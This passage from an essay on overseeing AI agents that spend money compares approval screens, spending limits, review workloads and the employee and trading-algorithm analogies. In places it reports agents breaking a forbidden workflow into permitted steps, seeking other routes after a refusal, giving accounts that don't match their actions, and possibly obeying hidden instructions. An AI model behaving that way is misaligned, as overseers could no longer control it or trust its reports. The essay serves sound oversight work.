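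Yan describes the difficulty of supervising agents as "semantic, not numerical". Everyone could see that $12 was a small amount, but they also had to notice that nobody had asked for insurance. This is a fair criticism of thresholds based only on amounts, but the two purchases together cost $37. A money limit can't make people notice such mistakes, but it can limit how much money is lost to them.

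Better information helps people judge an agent's requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. It copies individual invoices into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know what the report contains. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

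| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

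The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, but the improvement from the first to the third is large. The importer's approval screen could apply this by showing that the manager asked for pine, that the agent wants to buy $3,200 of oak, and that the purchase would bring the month's timber spending to $9,400.

A company can't rely on approvers to say when they are unable to judge an AI agent's work, because even careful reviewers may not realize what they have missed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked work by AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often not in a way that would have revealed the fault. Their success in finding faults varied widely from task to task, but their confidence stayed about the same.

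*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that the same user has to pursue a goal with the agent, give it permission and judge whether its actions are safe. Banks separate the maker from the checker partly to avoid this conflict. A second approver would help less if both approvers relied on the agent's summary.

The best way to defend the fifth premise is to ask people about fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Users who reject a plan may only want a different design, but the rejections suggest that people read plans. The importer's manager could approve one plan for the month's timber and let the software enforce it.

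### An employee or a trading algorithm

The importer could treat its agent like an employee with signing authority. A company can give an employee fairly loose limits because it has other ways to influence her. Her manager can ask why she bought something and dismiss her if the answer is bad. She also knows many unwritten rules, such as not letting the company's domain name lapse. On this analogy, the agent should start with a low limit and get a higher one after months of good purchases.

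Trading firms assume an algorithm has no judgment, so they test it, put hard blocks on its orders and keep a kill switch. An AI agent treated this way would get no extra freedom for good behavior and could not get a limit lifted by explaining its reasons.

In spending, an AI agent is more like a trading algorithm than an employee. The threat of dismissal doesn't deter an agent, and a replacement built on the same model will probably have the same weaknesses. *Agent Contracts* similarly argues that software can halt an agent but not punish it, so responsibility falls on whoever set its budget. A good record is also weaker evidence about an agent than about an employee. For example, the agent Lobstar Wilde had made many small gifts without trouble before its enormous one.

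The algorithm analogy works less well for everything else an agent can do. A trading algorithm can only send orders, and the firm can check them all at one gateway. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) contrasts this with an agent that might buy data from one service, request analysis from a second and pay a third to carry out a trade. A check on trades would miss the other purchases. For these other actions, the company can learn more from how it treats employees, who get only the keys and passwords their jobs require.

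Some features of AI agents fit neither analogy.

| Situation | Employee | Trading algorithm | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same instruction twice | Usually does the same thing, and can say why not | Does the same thing if conditions are the same | May do something different |
| A refusal | Usually asks what to do next | Follows its code | May look for another way |
| A message with hidden instructions | May be fooled, one person at a time | Can't read it | May obey, as may every copy of the model |

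The behavior in the first row makes testing less reliable. Davidovic and Tourpe trace it to language models choosing their words partly at random. An agent that makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of getting through 100 tests without one.

Questioning an agent is also less useful than it seems, because the agent can give a fluent reason for a purchase that doesn't match what it did. The monitoring software that Hossain and colleagues built therefore ignores the agent's account and works from a record of its actions. Abdelwahab adds that a person who realizes they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and can make things worse. Railway had an interest in emphasizing the agent's part in the deletion, but the tendency to keep going is a good reason to have software stop an agent after a serious error.

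### The cost of tight limits

A limit can also waste money. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) calls usage limits a "naïve" fix because an agent may reach its limit in the middle of a job. If a job needs $12 of computing and the limit is $10, the importer pays $10 for unfinished work. Before starting, the software should estimate the cost of the whole job and request more money if the budget is too small.

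Interruptions also slow agents down. Anthropic says business customers who replaced most approval requests with its automated check completed about 25% more code changes. These customers chose to switch and may already have been busier or more enthusiastic, so the check probably accounts for only part of the gain.

A low approval threshold can take up much of an approver's morning. Suppose the importer's agents make 300 purchases a day, of which 15 are above $500 and 180 are above $50. At 33 seconds per review, the median time on the best of the four screens, the manager would spend eight minutes a day with a $500 threshold and an hour and 40 minutes with a $50 threshold. With the lower threshold, most of her reviews would also come after the fiftieth, the point past which Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in twenty. Even the testers' average catch rate of 13.6%, used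 in the earlier formula for an approval threshold, would raise the break-even amount for a regular supplier from $100,000 to about $440,000, if a review still cost $15.

A threshold that is too low can leave a company with no approval step, because people who get too many requests may stop looking at them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, for example by switching on a mode that allows everything. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions in mid-2026 began in a mode that skips permission requests.

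*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes treating human attention as a limited budget, like money and risk. If the importer decides that its manager can properly review 15 requests a day, it could set the approval threshold at the amount that produces about that many. A hard cumulative limit would then control smaller purchases, and nobody would need to attend to it until the agents reached it.

Gong defends limits because they let people delegate more. The importer probably wouldn't leave an agent running overnight with access to its main account, but it might if the agent could spend at most $2,000. If the agent finds nothing worth buying within that limit, the company loses some opportunities. It can raise the limit once it knows how often that happens and what the missed purchases were worth.
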